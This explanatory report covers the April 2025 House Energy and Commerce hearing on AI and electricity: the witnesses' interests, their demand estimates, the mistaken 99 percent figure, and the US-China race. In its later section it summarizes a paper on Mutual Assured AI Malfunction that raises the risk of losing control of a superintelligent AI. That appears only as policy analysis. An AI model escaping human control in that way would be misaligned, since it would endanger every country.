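# The April 2025 House Energy and Commerce hearing on AI and energy, "Converting Energy into Intelligence"

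## What was the hearing, and who testified?

On April 9, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Converting Energy into Intelligence" on what the United States needs to lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Four witnesses testified: Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; Manish Bhatia, who runs global operations at the memory-chip maker Micron; David Turk, a former Deputy Secretary of Energy; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI data company Scale AI. The discussion that morning was mostly about electricity, because data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, need a great deal of it. Members also asked about China, tariffs, chip factories, state AI laws, privacy and safety testing.

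The idea for the hearing came from a talk by one of its witnesses. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, had heard Schmidt present *Genesis*, a book on AI that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger, at the Library of Congress. In the official record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), Guthrie recalls leaving convinced that all of Congress should hear the presentation. He arranged for his full committee to hear it instead. Guthrie had adopted his first witness's thesis before the questioning began. He told Schmidt that the talk and the book had given him "a sense of mission" and a direction for his time as chairman, and he summed up their message as the United States against China.

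A subcommittee would normally have held a hearing on this subject, and the Energy Subcommittee had held one on rising electricity demand on March 5, which Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2025) described for their law firm's clients in *Congress Holds Hearing on Energy and AI Data Centers*. Guthrie brought the subject to the full committee because AI affects everything it handles: energy, telecommunications, consumer privacy and health care. He also wanted an energy policy and a regulatory framework that most members of both parties could accept, because investors had told him how hard it is to commit money when the rules may change every two to four years. Forty-nine of the committee's 54 members attended, including every Democrat.

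### How such a hearing works

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hearing Notice* (2025) announced the date a week ahead. Each witness files a written statement for the record and then has five minutes to speak. Members then question the witnesses for five minutes each, alternating between the parties. Guthrie enforced the limit, including on himself, but the hearing still lasted more than four hours, according to a Washington Post report carried in Slashdot's *AI Industry Tells US Congress*.

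Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Wang about a national privacy law with seconds left in his five minutes, and Guthrie stopped the answer mid-sentence. Members who run out of time can send written questions afterwards, and the committee printed answers from all four witnesses at the back of the record. Members can also add documents to the record if nobody objects. Those added that day included a Cato Institute report on the cost of energy subsidies and a Harvard Law School report on how the public ends up paying for technology companies' power.

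Witnesses often make requests in writing that they don't mention aloud. *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), for instance, proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, ideally under the vice president, but Schmidt left the council out of his spoken opening.

A hearing ends without a vote, and a witness's recommendation has no legal force unless Congress writes it into law. Committees amend and vote on bills at separate meetings called markups. This committee had held one the day before on children's privacy and safety, as Guthrie noted in his prepared *Opening Statement* (2025). At that markup, it approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against posting sexual images, including AI-made fakes, without the subject's consent.

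### The witnesses and their interests

Schmidt chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he founded in 2021 to work on American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. He also invests in fusion, a still unproven way to generate electricity by fusing atomic nuclei. He told Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that he had invested in Commonwealth Fusion, a company in her district, and that he was chairman of a competitor on the West Coast. He urged the government in writing to declare fusion a national priority and back it with "targeted investments," without mentioning those holdings. He did say in his spoken opening that he and others were investing in fusion, but that it would not arrive soon enough to meet the need. An investor interested only in his own returns would probably not have volunteered that, which makes it easier to take his main request, for energy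 of every kind and quickly, at face value.

Schmidt also introduced the term "superintelligence" but used it inconsistently. In his opening, it meant AI more capable than humans. A few minutes later, answering Guthrie, he described a machine smarter than a whole group of people combined, which is a much higher bar. Both definitions go beyond what he called artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level abilities. His forecast that superintelligence could come within a decade referred to the first definition.

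Bhatia made the most specific requests. His company, Micron, is the only American manufacturer of memory chips, which hold the data that AI processors work on. It plans to spend more than $100 billion over 20 years on factories in Idaho, New York and Virginia. Micron receives money under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes U.S. semiconductor manufacturing and research. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, put the law's investment at $52 billion. Schmidt, who had supported the law, rounded the figure to $50 billion, with $10 billion for research and $40 billion for domestic production.

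Chip makers can also claim the Section 48D tax credit for part of what they invest in a factory, but the credit was due to expire. The *Written Statement of Manish Bhatia* (2025) asks Congress to extend it for at least five years and raise it to 35 percent, arguing that a chip factory costs 35 to 45 percent more to build in the United States than in Asia. That may well be right, but it is the industry's own estimate, offered in support of a subsidy.

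Micron also has a stake as a very large electricity customer. Bhatia expected each new factory to draw about 400 megawatts, which he compared to the needs of 300,000 homes. Megawatts measure power, the rate at which electricity flows. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is the total that flows over a period, so a factory drawing 400 megawatts around the clock uses about 3,500 gigawatt-hours a year. People at the hearing often said "energy" where an engineer would say "power." The difference matters because a grid has to meet peak demand as well as the total for the year.

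Turk's stake was political more than commercial. He had spent four years as the second-ranking official in President Biden's Department of Energy before becoming a visiting fellow at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, and much of what he defended was that administration's work. At the center of it stood two federal tax credits for new low-emission power plants, which the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created. The first, 45Y, pays according to the electricity a plant generates; the other, 48E, covers part of the cost of building it. Both are "technology-neutral," meaning that any type of plant can qualify if its emissions are low enough. (48E is easy to confuse with Micron's 48D, which has nothing to do with power plants.)

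Turk argued in his written testimony (*One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony*, 2025) that repealing the two credits would delay AI and raise household bills. He also praised the Department of Energy's loans to utilities, including nearly $23 billion in conditional commitments that the department announced in January 2025, days before Biden left office. He cited federal agencies and outside analysts for most of his figures, so readers can check them.

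Pallone addressed all his questions to Turk. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, spent most of his five minutes questioning Turk about the Biden administration's pause in approving new exports of liquefied natural gas. Turk said the pause had nothing to do with gas used domestically.

Wang's recommendations were close to what his company was selling. Scale AI supplies the data, much of it written or checked by human experts, that AI models learn from. In the *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025), he named Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as customers, along with the Department of Defense, for which Scale was building an AI system for military planning called Thunderforge. He told Congress that whichever country wins on data will almost certainly win the AI race. He recommended a national AI data reserve, public investment in preparing government data for AI, and a requirement that each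 agency start, within a year, a large program using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than only answering questions). Scale could expect to compete for much of that work, so Wang was hardly a neutral judge of how much data matters compared with chips or electricity. That doesn't make his advice wrong, and he had experience dealing with the agencies he complained were stuck in pilot projects.

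Guthrie introduced Wang as a 24-year-old, but that age was some years out of date; The Japan Times gave it as 28. In June 2025, Wang left Scale to join Meta, one of the customers he had named, as Meta bought a large stake in Scale.

Wang also wanted one federal standard for AI in place of differing state laws. Congress would do this through preemption, the power of federal law to override state law on the same matter. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called for preemption on both privacy and AI, so the committee did not divide strictly by party. Schmidt used the word when discussing the rules that delay new power lines, not state AI laws.

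No witness represented a utility, a grid operator, or a consumer or civil-liberties group. The witness list does not include Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, though people sometimes name her as a witness.

### Two opening statements

Days before the hearing, President Trump had announced sweeping new tariffs, and stock markets were falling. On April 8 he signed orders to let coal plants due for retirement keep running. House Republicans were about to vote on a budget resolution, the outline for a later tax and spending bill, and Democrats expected that bill to repeal the energy tax credits. In a March speech to Congress, Trump had also threatened to repeal the CHIPS Act.

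The hearing followed the shock of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model had rivaled the best American ones about three months before. Sokler and colleagues wrote in March that DeepSeek had made it less clear how much investment AI would need in data centers and power plants, since the company reported using far less computing than its American rivals. Schmidt and Wang instead concluded that China was now very close behind, which fit the chairman's theme better.

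Guthrie opened by saying that America has the brainpower and the capital but lacks "the energy and the correct regulatory framework." He offered Europe as the example to avoid. He said its rules had made it uncompetitive, and that he had read the American economy was now about 80 percent larger than Europe's, after the two had been of similar size in 2008. He wanted to protect privacy, but not in a "heavy-handed way that stifles innovation." He had made a similar argument in a March op-ed, quoted by Axios (2025), in which he rejected "suffocating regulation" and favored narrowly tailored rules for AI. He insisted that the United States had to win against China for the sake of the world, but allowed that it might win even if the committee got things wrong.

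Pallone began by saying that this would be a bipartisan conversation in normal times, which these were not. He said Republicans talked constantly about winning the AI race while acting as if they were trying to lose it. Tariffs, he said, had raised the price of steel, aluminum and chips, all of which are needed for the AI build-out. The tax credits that Republicans were preparing to repeal supported, by his count, well over 90 percent of the generation about to join the grid. He also cited the threat to the CHIPS Act and what he called a secret list of energy grants and loans that the administration meant to cancel.

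He said that more demand for electricity could be good, so long as it did not make power unaffordable or unreliable for families or leave them paying for infrastructure that private companies needed. He also wanted a better estimate of how much demand would grow. His starting point on regulation, unlike Guthrie's, was privacy. He said companies had trained AI systems on Americans' personal information without their knowledge or consent, so the "bedrock" of any AI law had to be a privacy law that limits what companies collect, use and share.

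Despite their differences, Guthrie and Pallone both relied on the premise that investors cannot plan around rules that keep changing. Guthrie had said so directly, and Pallone's complaints were largely about rules that had changed, or might soon, within the first 80 days of a new administration. When Pallone questioned him, Turk said that people planning data centers want stable policy, and that even uncertainty over whether Congress would repeal the credits would discourage investment in the power they need.

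## How much electricity did the witnesses say AI needs, and who should pay for it?

Pallone had asked for a better estimate of how much demand would grow. The witnesses gave him several estimates that are hard to compare. Some cover only data centers and others the whole country, and some measure power while others give a share of the year's electricity.

Schmidt's numbers were the largest. He said companies were planning data centers of 10 gigawatts each. He was more guarded in writing, where he described discussions of sites needing 1 to 5 gigawatts, "even up to 10." He told the committee that one of the most likely estimates was that data centers would need 29 more gigawatts by 2027 and "67 more gigawatts by 2030," but he didn't say who had made it. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, asked him to go over the scale again, he spoke of about 90 gigawatts in the next three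 to five years. That is close to 96, the sum of 29 and 67, so he probably meant the 67 to come on top of the 29. He called the scale "insane, in terms of a build." By his count the country has roughly 90 nuclear plants, so meeting the demand would be like building all of them again.

Turk relied on an estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, that data centers used 4.4 percent of U.S. electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. He noted in writing that these figures include cryptocurrency mining and video streaming as well as AI. He considered this the most rigorous estimate available, but the top of the range is almost twice the bottom, even though 2028 was only three years away.

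Bhatia said each Micron factory would need about 400 megawatts, and he expected the company's total U.S. demand to reach 2 gigawatts by 2040. He also cited an estimate that national demand could rise by 128 gigawatts, or more than 15 percent, within five years. Turk's written testimony attributes that estimate to Grid Strategies, a consulting firm. The estimate covers all sources of demand, including new factories, electric vehicles and electric heating as well as data centers. The same kind of five-year forecast was 23 gigawatts two years earlier. Because it has grown more than fivefold since then, it could presumably shrink too.

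AI's electricity needs depend heavily on how efficient the computers become. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, paraphrased the head of the chip designer Nvidia as saying that AI now needs easily 100 times more computation. But Bhatia pointed out that a new generation of chips arrives every 18 to 24 months and does the same work with less power. Ocasio-Cortez recalled that natural gas prices fell 8 percent after DeepSeek announced that it had used 50 to 75 percent less energy.

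### The 99 percent figure

The hearing's most widely repeated number was almost certainly a mistake. In the transcript published by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Schmidt says many people think his industry's share of demand "will go from 3 percent to 99 percent of total generation." He probably meant 9 percent. The 99 percent figure does not appear in his written testimony. Rick Allen, a Georgia Republican, later told him that data centers could use upwards of 9 percent of U.S. electricity by about 2030, and Schmidt did not dispute it in his answer.

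Schmidt's forecast in his next sentence also rules out the 99 percent figure. If 96 gigawatts of new data centers ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year, they would use about 840 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is 1,000 gigawatt-hours). That is about a fifth of the roughly 4,300 terawatt-hours that American power plants generated in 2024. Actual use would be lower, because data centers don't run at full power all year. To use 99 percent of the 2024 total, they would have to draw about 486 gigawatts continuously, five times what Schmidt forecast, leaving almost nothing for anyone else. If everyone else kept using what they use now, data centers would need more than ten times the electricity the whole world generates to reach 99 percent of the American total.

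The 96 gigawatts don't quite match the 9 percent either. They come closer when compared with peak demand, which is at most about 850 gigawatts based on Bhatia's figures. They would add about 11 percent to that peak.

One number in Schmidt's written testimony is on the same scale as the 99 percent. He wrote that the future of computation would require "potentially 100x more energy." If all other use stayed the same, a hundredfold rise from the 2023 level would take data centers to around 80 percent of the country's electricity. He gave no date for the increase, so it would be hard to plan a grid around it.

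The press mostly took the 99 percent figure at face value. Wilkins, in *Former Google CEO Tells Congress That 99 Percent of All Electricity* on the website Futurism, reported what "many people think" as something Schmidt had told Congress would happen soon. Gülen (2025), in *Eric Schmidt says AI could eat 99% of the world’s energy*, correctly described the figure as a share of electricity generation, but the headline applied it to all the world's energy. By May, Fanatical Futurist's *Eric Schmidt says AI and ASI will consume 99% of the planets* (2025) had added a deadline of 2030. That article opens with the same passage about a Harlan Ellison story as Wilkins's, so it hardly counts as separate confirmation. It also puts AI's use at one terawatt of generating capacity by 2030, which would produce less than a third of the world's electricity even if it ran nonstop.

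*Ex-Google CEO details massive AI energy needs at House hearing* (Buntz, 2025) covered the testimony more carefully, reporting it alongside an International Energy Agency projection that data centers' electricity consumption worldwide would more than double by 2030.

Schmidt later used a much lower figure. Writing in Fortune (2026) in March 2026, he recalled his testimony and cited the Lawrence Berkeley projection of up to 12 percent by 2028, the same estimate Turk had presented at the hearing. He left out the lower end of the range and called 12 percent more than triple the 2024 share, although it is less than triple the laboratory's figure for 2023.

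### Which power plants could be ready in time?

The other witnesses broadly agreed with Schmidt that the country needed every kind of energy, but members were more interested in which kinds to favor. Many Republicans wanted baseload power, which is electricity supplied steadily around the clock. Bhatia gave them a good reason when he said that a dip in power lasting a fraction of a second can cost a chip factory tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

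John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked Schmidt why he no longer favored moving away from fossil fuels for baseload power. Schmidt said there was no choice, because renewables might get the country only 25 or 30 percent of the way. Joyce then asked him to confirm that renewables cannot provide baseload power. Schmidt replied, "Not correct," and said that renewables with batteries now cost about the same as new natural gas, partly because demand for gas had grown so much. Moments later, Schmidt stressed how much Micron needs baseload power and told Joyce that Joyce's premise was correct.

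Those answers are consistent if batteries can make solar and wind power steady. Schmidt thought they could, and later said the storage problem had "largely been solved." That looks too optimistic. In a forecast Turk quoted in writing, the federal Energy Information Administration expected new batteries to let solar farms supply electricity "for more hours of the day," but a data center needs electricity 24 hours a day, even during a cloudy week.

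Turk argued for renewables mainly because they could be built quickly. The same agency expected renewables and storage to make up 93 percent of the capacity added to the grid in 2025. Gas plants took longer because turbine manufacturers had order backlogs stretching beyond 2029. Turk quoted John Ketchum, chief executive of the power company NextEra, who said a wind project takes 12 months to build and a solar project 18, while new gas plants would mean waiting until "2030 or later." Ketchum also estimated that the cost of a gas plant had tripled, from $785 per kilowatt in 2022 to about $2,400. Ketchum had an interest in the comparison because NextEra builds a great deal of wind and solar, but the company also runs 26 gigawatts of gas plants and knows what they cost. Another energy company had told Peters that a gas plant now takes five years and solar can take less than one.

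Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, countered that barely any of the money in large deals to power data centers was going to wind, solar or batteries. His examples included $1.6 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island and $10 billion for a gas plant at Homer City, both in Pennsylvania. These deals don't contradict the 93 percent figure, which covers everything joining the grid rather than just the biggest deals for AI.

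The 93 percent figure needs some care because it measures capacity, the most that a plant can produce at any moment. The agency expected developers to add 32 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, and it expected solar generation to rise by 73 terawatt-hours. Plants of that size running nonstop for a year would produce about 280 terawatt-hours. Some of the gap exists because panels installed in the autumn generate little that year, but night and weather cause most of it.

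Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican and former utility regulator, made a related objection about price. She said that people who call solar and wind the cheapest sources leave out what customers also pay for transmission lines and for backup plants that run when there is no sun or wind. Turk had been using "levelized cost," which is roughly a plant's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it produces. He replied that planners should think about the whole grid, which came close to conceding the point. Neither gave a figure that included the extra costs, so her objection weakens the claim that renewables are cheapest but doesn't show that anything else is cheaper.

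She also asked why the government should subsidize power that isn't dispatchable, meaning that grid operators can't turn it up when they need it. The grid operators who had testified a week earlier all said they were short of dispatchable power. Schmidt answered that it was fine to subsidize renewables because oil and gas receive subsidies too.

Schmidt was less consistent about old coal plants. He agreed with Fedorchak that the country should stop retiring plants that are still somewhat economic. Later he told Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, that it probably made sense to retire coal plants and replace them with gas. Evans asked how that would work while gas turbines were on back order, and Schmidt said he was not expert enough to give a precise answer. Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, described a coal plant that opened in his district in 2012. He said that if it closes early,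 customers will pay for both the plant and its replacement.

Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, proposed using small modular reactors, which companies could build largely in factories. He wanted to put them on the sites of closed power plants, where transmission lines already exist, and called this the quickest way to meet the demand. Schmidt agreed that small reactors were "the right answer," but added that the United States had none in use and that even a fast approval takes 12 years. Reusing the old lines is sensible, but the reactors could not help much by 2030.

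Schmidt expected several companies to demonstrate fusion by about 2030 but did not foresee abundant fusion power until 2040 to 2045. He said a typical device would produce 400 megawatts, so it would take 240 of them to supply the 96 gigawatts he wanted within five years.

### Why new power takes so long to connect

Before a new power plant can connect to the grid, its developer has to apply to the grid operator, which studies whether the existing lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades they need. The waiting list is called the interconnection queue. Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican, said that in some regions projects wait five years before anyone studies them. In central Ohio, data centers had signed agreements for 5,000 megawatts by 2030, while two gas plants a company had just announced there would supply 400. Schmidt called the delays "crazy," since the developers had the money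 and could build the plants.

New transmission lines can take even longer, an average of 18 years according to Schmidt. Bhatia gave the example of the Boardman to Hemingway line, which would run about 300 miles between Oregon and Idaho. Its developers had proposed it almost 21 years earlier and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on permitting, but Bhatia said work had not even started.

Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, said the line matters because the Pacific Northwest and the mountain region need the most power in different seasons. The Pacific Northwest uses the most electricity in winter, for home heating, but its dams produce the most in the warmer months, when the snow melts. The mountain region needs the most power in summer, for irrigation and air conditioning. A strong enough line would let each region send its surplus to the other and get more out of its existing plants.

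The parties came closest to agreement on permitting. Turk, Bhatia, Peters and Schrier supported the Energy Permitting Reform Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2024 that did not pass, and Schrier promised Republicans that a similar bill would get Democratic votes. Bhatia also complained that Micron had to file similar paperwork with federal and state agencies for its New York project, even where the requirements matched.

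Grid-enhancing technologies let existing lines carry more power. The day before the hearing, Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced a bill to reward utilities for using them. Fedorchak supported the technologies "100 percent" but warned that people who don't know the grid mistake them for a simple solution.

### Who would pay?

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. If demand grows faster than supply, the price of power rises for everyone. When a utility builds a power line or substation to serve a data center, it recovers the cost through its rates, so other customers help pay unless regulators assign that cost to the data center.

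Turk spoke almost entirely about supply. He said repealing the 45Y and 48E tax credits would cost the average household $140 to $220 a year, and more than $400 in six states, including Texas and New York. He took the estimate from Energy Innovation, a climate policy think tank that had combined the results of several studies. He also cited the Rhodium Group, a research firm, which estimated an increase of $111 to $184 by 2030 and roughly twice that by 2035, though its analysis also assumed weaker pollution standards. The estimates are similar enough to be credible, but they cover only energy costs, not what households pay for the credits as taxpayers.

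Congress cut the credits back three months later. Under the tax law Trump signed on July 4, 2025, a solar or wind project qualifies only if construction began by July 4, 2026, or the plant is running by the end of 2027. Nuclear, geothermal and storage projects can still receive the full credits if construction begins by the end of 2033. Turk's figures assumed a complete repeal. The law stops short of that, but it ends the credits soonest for solar and wind, which he had called the quickest sources to build.

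Tariffs could also make power more expensive. Turk said he could not think of a worse policy for powering AI quickly, and Schmidt said that tariffs "are tax increases" and "generally bad." In response to Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat, Turk confirmed that they would raise the price of the steel and aluminum in transmission lines. DeGette then asked Bhatia about a Reuters report that Micron would add a tariff surcharge to some products starting that day. Bhatia called the tariffs "an evolving situation" and did not confirm or deny the report.

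Some of the Democrats' numbers were less reliable. Kevin Mullin of California said the tariffs would add $3,800 a year to Americans' utility bills, which is more than most households spend on electricity. Economists at Yale had published the same figure, but as the tariffs' cost to a household across everything it buys.

Early that afternoon, while the committee was still in session, Trump paused most of the new country-by-country tariffs for 90 days. He kept a 10 percent tariff on most imports and raised the rate on Chinese goods. The pause did not cover the separate tariffs on steel and aluminum, so DeGette's point about transmission lines still held.

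The witnesses gave much less of an answer about who should pay for the lines and substations. Castor brought up *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School report by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe. She said they doubted utilities' assurances that other customers don't pay data centers' costs, and thought that rate structures and secret contracts could be passing those costs to the public. Turk responded by defending the tax credits, which would help with the price of electricity by making power plants cheaper but don't determine who pays for lines and substations. He defended the credits again when Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, asked how the states and the federal government divide responsibility for deciding who pays for grid improvements.

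Ocasio-Cortez asked whether a utility that builds a substation so that a gas plant can serve an AI data center passes the cost on in its rates. Turk first returned to the tax credits, but when she pressed him, he agreed that higher consumption from AI would show up in people's bills. She said that some New York families were already paying $1,200 a month and that the infrastructure would be privately owned.

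Schmidt wanted to address rising prices with more supply and competition, and he did not want Congress to set prices. He mentioned that Google had built its own substations for its data center in Ohio. If other companies did the same, it would solve at least part of the problem that worried Castor and Ocasio-Cortez.

Within a year, politicians outside the committee had taken up the issue. Schmidt's Fortune article described a White House pledge for technology companies, made in response to public fears about the cost of data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a national moratorium, and the Republican governor of Florida and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both said their residents should not pay higher bills to power AI.

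The Energy Subcommittee returned to the subject on April 29, 2026. According to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *House Energy & Commerce Energy Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), a lobbying firm's memo, members of both parties agreed that data centers should pay their fair share without shifting costs onto families, and that accurate demand forecasts were essential. They disagreed about whether the states could solve the problem alone. Kelly had asked Turk a similar question a year earlier.

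## Why did the witnesses say the United States must beat China, and how?

Schmidt wanted that much electricity because of China. He told the committee that if China reached superintelligence first, the balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict or deal with, and that this worried him much more than Taiwan did. The other witnesses and members of both parties also talked about a race, and nobody argued that the United States should stay out of it.

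### Could a six-month lead be permanent?

Schmidt said some people expect human-level AI within three to four years, and that his industry believed superintelligence could follow within a decade. When Weber asked what would happen if China had better AI, Schmidt said a competitor only six months behind would find it almost impossible to catch up "if the slope of innovation is near vertical," so America had to get there first.

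The argument depends mostly on that slope, which Schmidt explained more fully in writing. He described AI systems that train on data they generate themselves, "relying only on electricity to advance." He expected this first in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check its own work without waiting for an experiment. An AI that programs well could then help build a better AI, which would program better still.

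The faster AI improves, the more a six-month lead matters. If AI's abilities double every year, a country six months behind has about 70 percent of the leader's ability. If they double every month, it has less than 2 percent. In both cases, though, the country behind reaches the leader's present level six months later. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those six months to stop its rival, perhaps by disabling the rival's computers or weapons. Schmidt described attacks that China might make with such a lead, but he didn't say what the United States would do with one.

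Schmidt's own testimony also gives reasons to doubt that progress would become so steep. An AI that needs only electricity would still have to wait for power plants and transmission lines, which he said take far too long to build. He wrote that biology and other fields need real-world experiments, so a superhuman mathematician might not produce new weapons at the same speed. Rivals can also copy advances. Wang told the committee that China had "very quickly replicated" American algorithms, and Schmidt said DeepSeek was already on par with some of the top models. Schmidt could reply that copying will stop working once AI does most of the research, which may be true but had not happened by the time he testified.

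Schmidt expected self-training to work first in mathematics and programming. He said the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students within a year, and that AI programmers would replace traditional ones, though he gave no date for the second forecast. Success in these fields would support the first step of his argument, but it would not show that progress becomes near vertical, because that also depends on power plants and real-world experiments.

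Wang expected AI to affect national security first through cyberattacks, with AI agents in large data centers breaking into American systems. Schmidt told Palmer that within five years China would be able to attack American infrastructure in ways the United States could not defend against. He had earlier told Guthrie there was evidence that AI would find "zero-day exploits," or previously unseen ways of attacking software. But Schmidt also wrote that AI could detect and stop such attacks far faster than people working alone, so a country with good AI of its own might still be able to defend itself.

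### What would winning mean?

Cliff Bentz, an Oregon Republican, had been reading about Oppenheimer, whose goal was a bomb, and asked what the goal was in AI. No one else at the hearing asked this. Wang answered that AI could help the economy grow, speed up science and serve as a weapon. His answer explained why AI is valuable, but not how anyone would know that the race was over.

Bentz asked because he thought the country might need to waive environmental rules and other protections to move quickly enough, and he wanted the best argument to give the public for doing so. According to the committee's transcript, Wang replied that AI would let the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments "effectively take over the world" over time, by spreading their ideology and invading other countries. Bhatia said the United States had to keep its advantage in chips. Schmidt said every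 American would have the equivalent of Einstein on their phone in five to ten years, and asked, "What if that Einstein is a Chinese one?"

Bentz said the goal was still "not as clear as I would like," and he was right to be dissatisfied. Schmidt's Einstein would be a product that people choose, and Americans could presumably use a Chinese one and an American one at the same time. Competition to sell products has no set end, though a race to build a decisive weapon might. If that is the race, Congress would need to know what the weapon does and whether the United States could survive being second. Bhatia, whose factories take many years to pay off, told Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, that he expected a race of 15 or 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that six months could settle it.

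### The paper Schmidt and Wang had just published

A month before the hearing, Schmidt and Wang had described the same race as a danger to everyone in it, in a paper written with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country rushing toward superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it loses control of its AI, every country is at risk. If it keeps control, it might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, for example by finding all of its rivals' nuclear submarines, so that they could no longer deter it.

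Rivals who understand this have a reason to stop the project before it is finished. They could hack the computers to spoil the AI's training, or bomb the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

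Much of what the two men asked of Congress is consistent with the paper, which recommends making advanced chips at home, easing immigration for AI scientists and using AI in the armed forces. A country can do all of that without trying to reach superintelligence first.

"Get there first" is much harder to fit. If a six-month lead would settle everything, China would have a strong reason to sabotage the American project before it succeeded. If the lead would settle less, being first is less urgent. Schmidt and Wang did not raise this problem at the hearing, although it affects what they were asking for. A 10-gigawatt data center would be hard to hide, and their paper recommends building AI infrastructure far from population centers. Wang warned that an enemy could cut off AI systems by attacking the grid and said this was a reason to protect it better, but he didn't mention that an American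 attempt to win might provoke the attack.

The threat of sabotage could also help the United States by discouraging China from making its own attempt. But a policy of threatening any country that gets too close is meant to stop every country from getting there first.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman criticized the race more directly in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper that appeared a few months before the hearing. They argue that the main reason for racing, the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also makes racing so dangerous. They say a race raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and could concentrate enough power to undermine democracy in the winning country. They would rather have governments agree to hold back and check that the others do the same.

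In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues reply to proposals of this kind. They argue that states put their own strength first because no authority stands above them, and that voluntary pauses by companies won't change that. They therefore rely on threats more than trust, but they also want governments to have some view into one another's data centers, which an agreement would also need. The two positions are closer than they look, and both differ from what the committee heard. Schmidt wrote that dialogue with China "remains crucial" for preventing AI-enabled bioterrorism and accidental escalation, but he left this out of his spoken opening.

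### Wang's scorecard

Wang divided AI into computing power, algorithms and data. He told Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, that the United States was still ahead on computing, that the two countries were probably level on algorithms, and that China had an "immeasurable lead" on data.

He credited the lead on computing to Nvidia's chips and, in writing, to American limits on chip exports to China. He also warned that chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei were quickly closing the gap. Schmidt told Weber that China has very large power supplies and does not share America's shortage, so if the United States was still ahead on computing, electricity alone does not decide who leads.

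Some of Wang's evidence about chips was weak. He wrote that China would spend at least $110 billion on chip manufacturing in 2025, citing a news report based on a forecast by SEMI, an industry group. But SEMI expected spending on chip-making equipment to be $110 billion worldwide, including $38 billion in China.

Wang's claim about data is the hardest to check. He said China spends billions of dollars a year on data prepared for AI, a figure from his own company's analysis of public documents, and that it was building seven centers for labeling data. He traced China's lead to its surveillance programs, which collect huge numbers of face images. Those images are useful for facial recognition, but it isn't obvious that they help an AI write software or prove theorems. American AI companies also buy a lot of data privately. Scale alone paid the people who produce it nearly $500 million in 2024.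 Wang compared the two governments' efforts but gave no comparable figure for each country's total spending, so his testimony may not be enough to measure China's lead.

### A data reserve, AI agents and American standards

Wang's main remedy was a national AI data reserve, a central store of government data that agencies could share and use in their AI systems. He told Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that without one, American defense and intelligence systems could be far behind China's in five to ten years. The Department of Defense was already working on its own version, and Wang wanted one for the whole government.

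Schmidt gave a good reason for caution when he told Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, that all of the federal government's data was insecure and under attack from China and others. If so, putting it in one place would create a very attractive target. Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, said the administration was using personal information held by the tax and housing agencies to target immigrants, which made it hard to trust the government with a larger collection. Wang agreed that the government's collection of sensitive data needed limits but did not say what they should be.

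The government has since started a narrower program, the Genesis Mission. Scientific American described it as an effort led by the Department of Energy and its 17 national laboratories to pool federal scientific data and computing power for research. Like Wang's reserve, it brings government data together for AI, but scientific data raises fewer privacy problems than tax or health records.

Wang also wanted AI agents in every agency. Agencies had identified more than 1,700 uses for AI, he wrote, but none had made meaningful progress. He suggested using agents, supervised by people, to process veterans' health care paperwork and detect tax fraud, and said they could cut some government processes from years to weeks. Schmidt's complaints to Carter suggest why adopting agents might be slow. He said the government buys software as if it were hardware, paying for a fixed result even though software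 needs constant work, and that many of its databases still use COBOL, a programming language from around 1960.

Wang expected many countries to have to choose soon between American and Chinese AI. They had faced a similar choice over 5G mobile networks, and he thought the United States had promoted its technology too weakly then. His last proposal was for Congress to give more money and staff to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NIST would work out how to test whether an AI system is accurate, or whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would then promote those tests through the AI safety institutes that Britain, Japan, France and other countries had set up.

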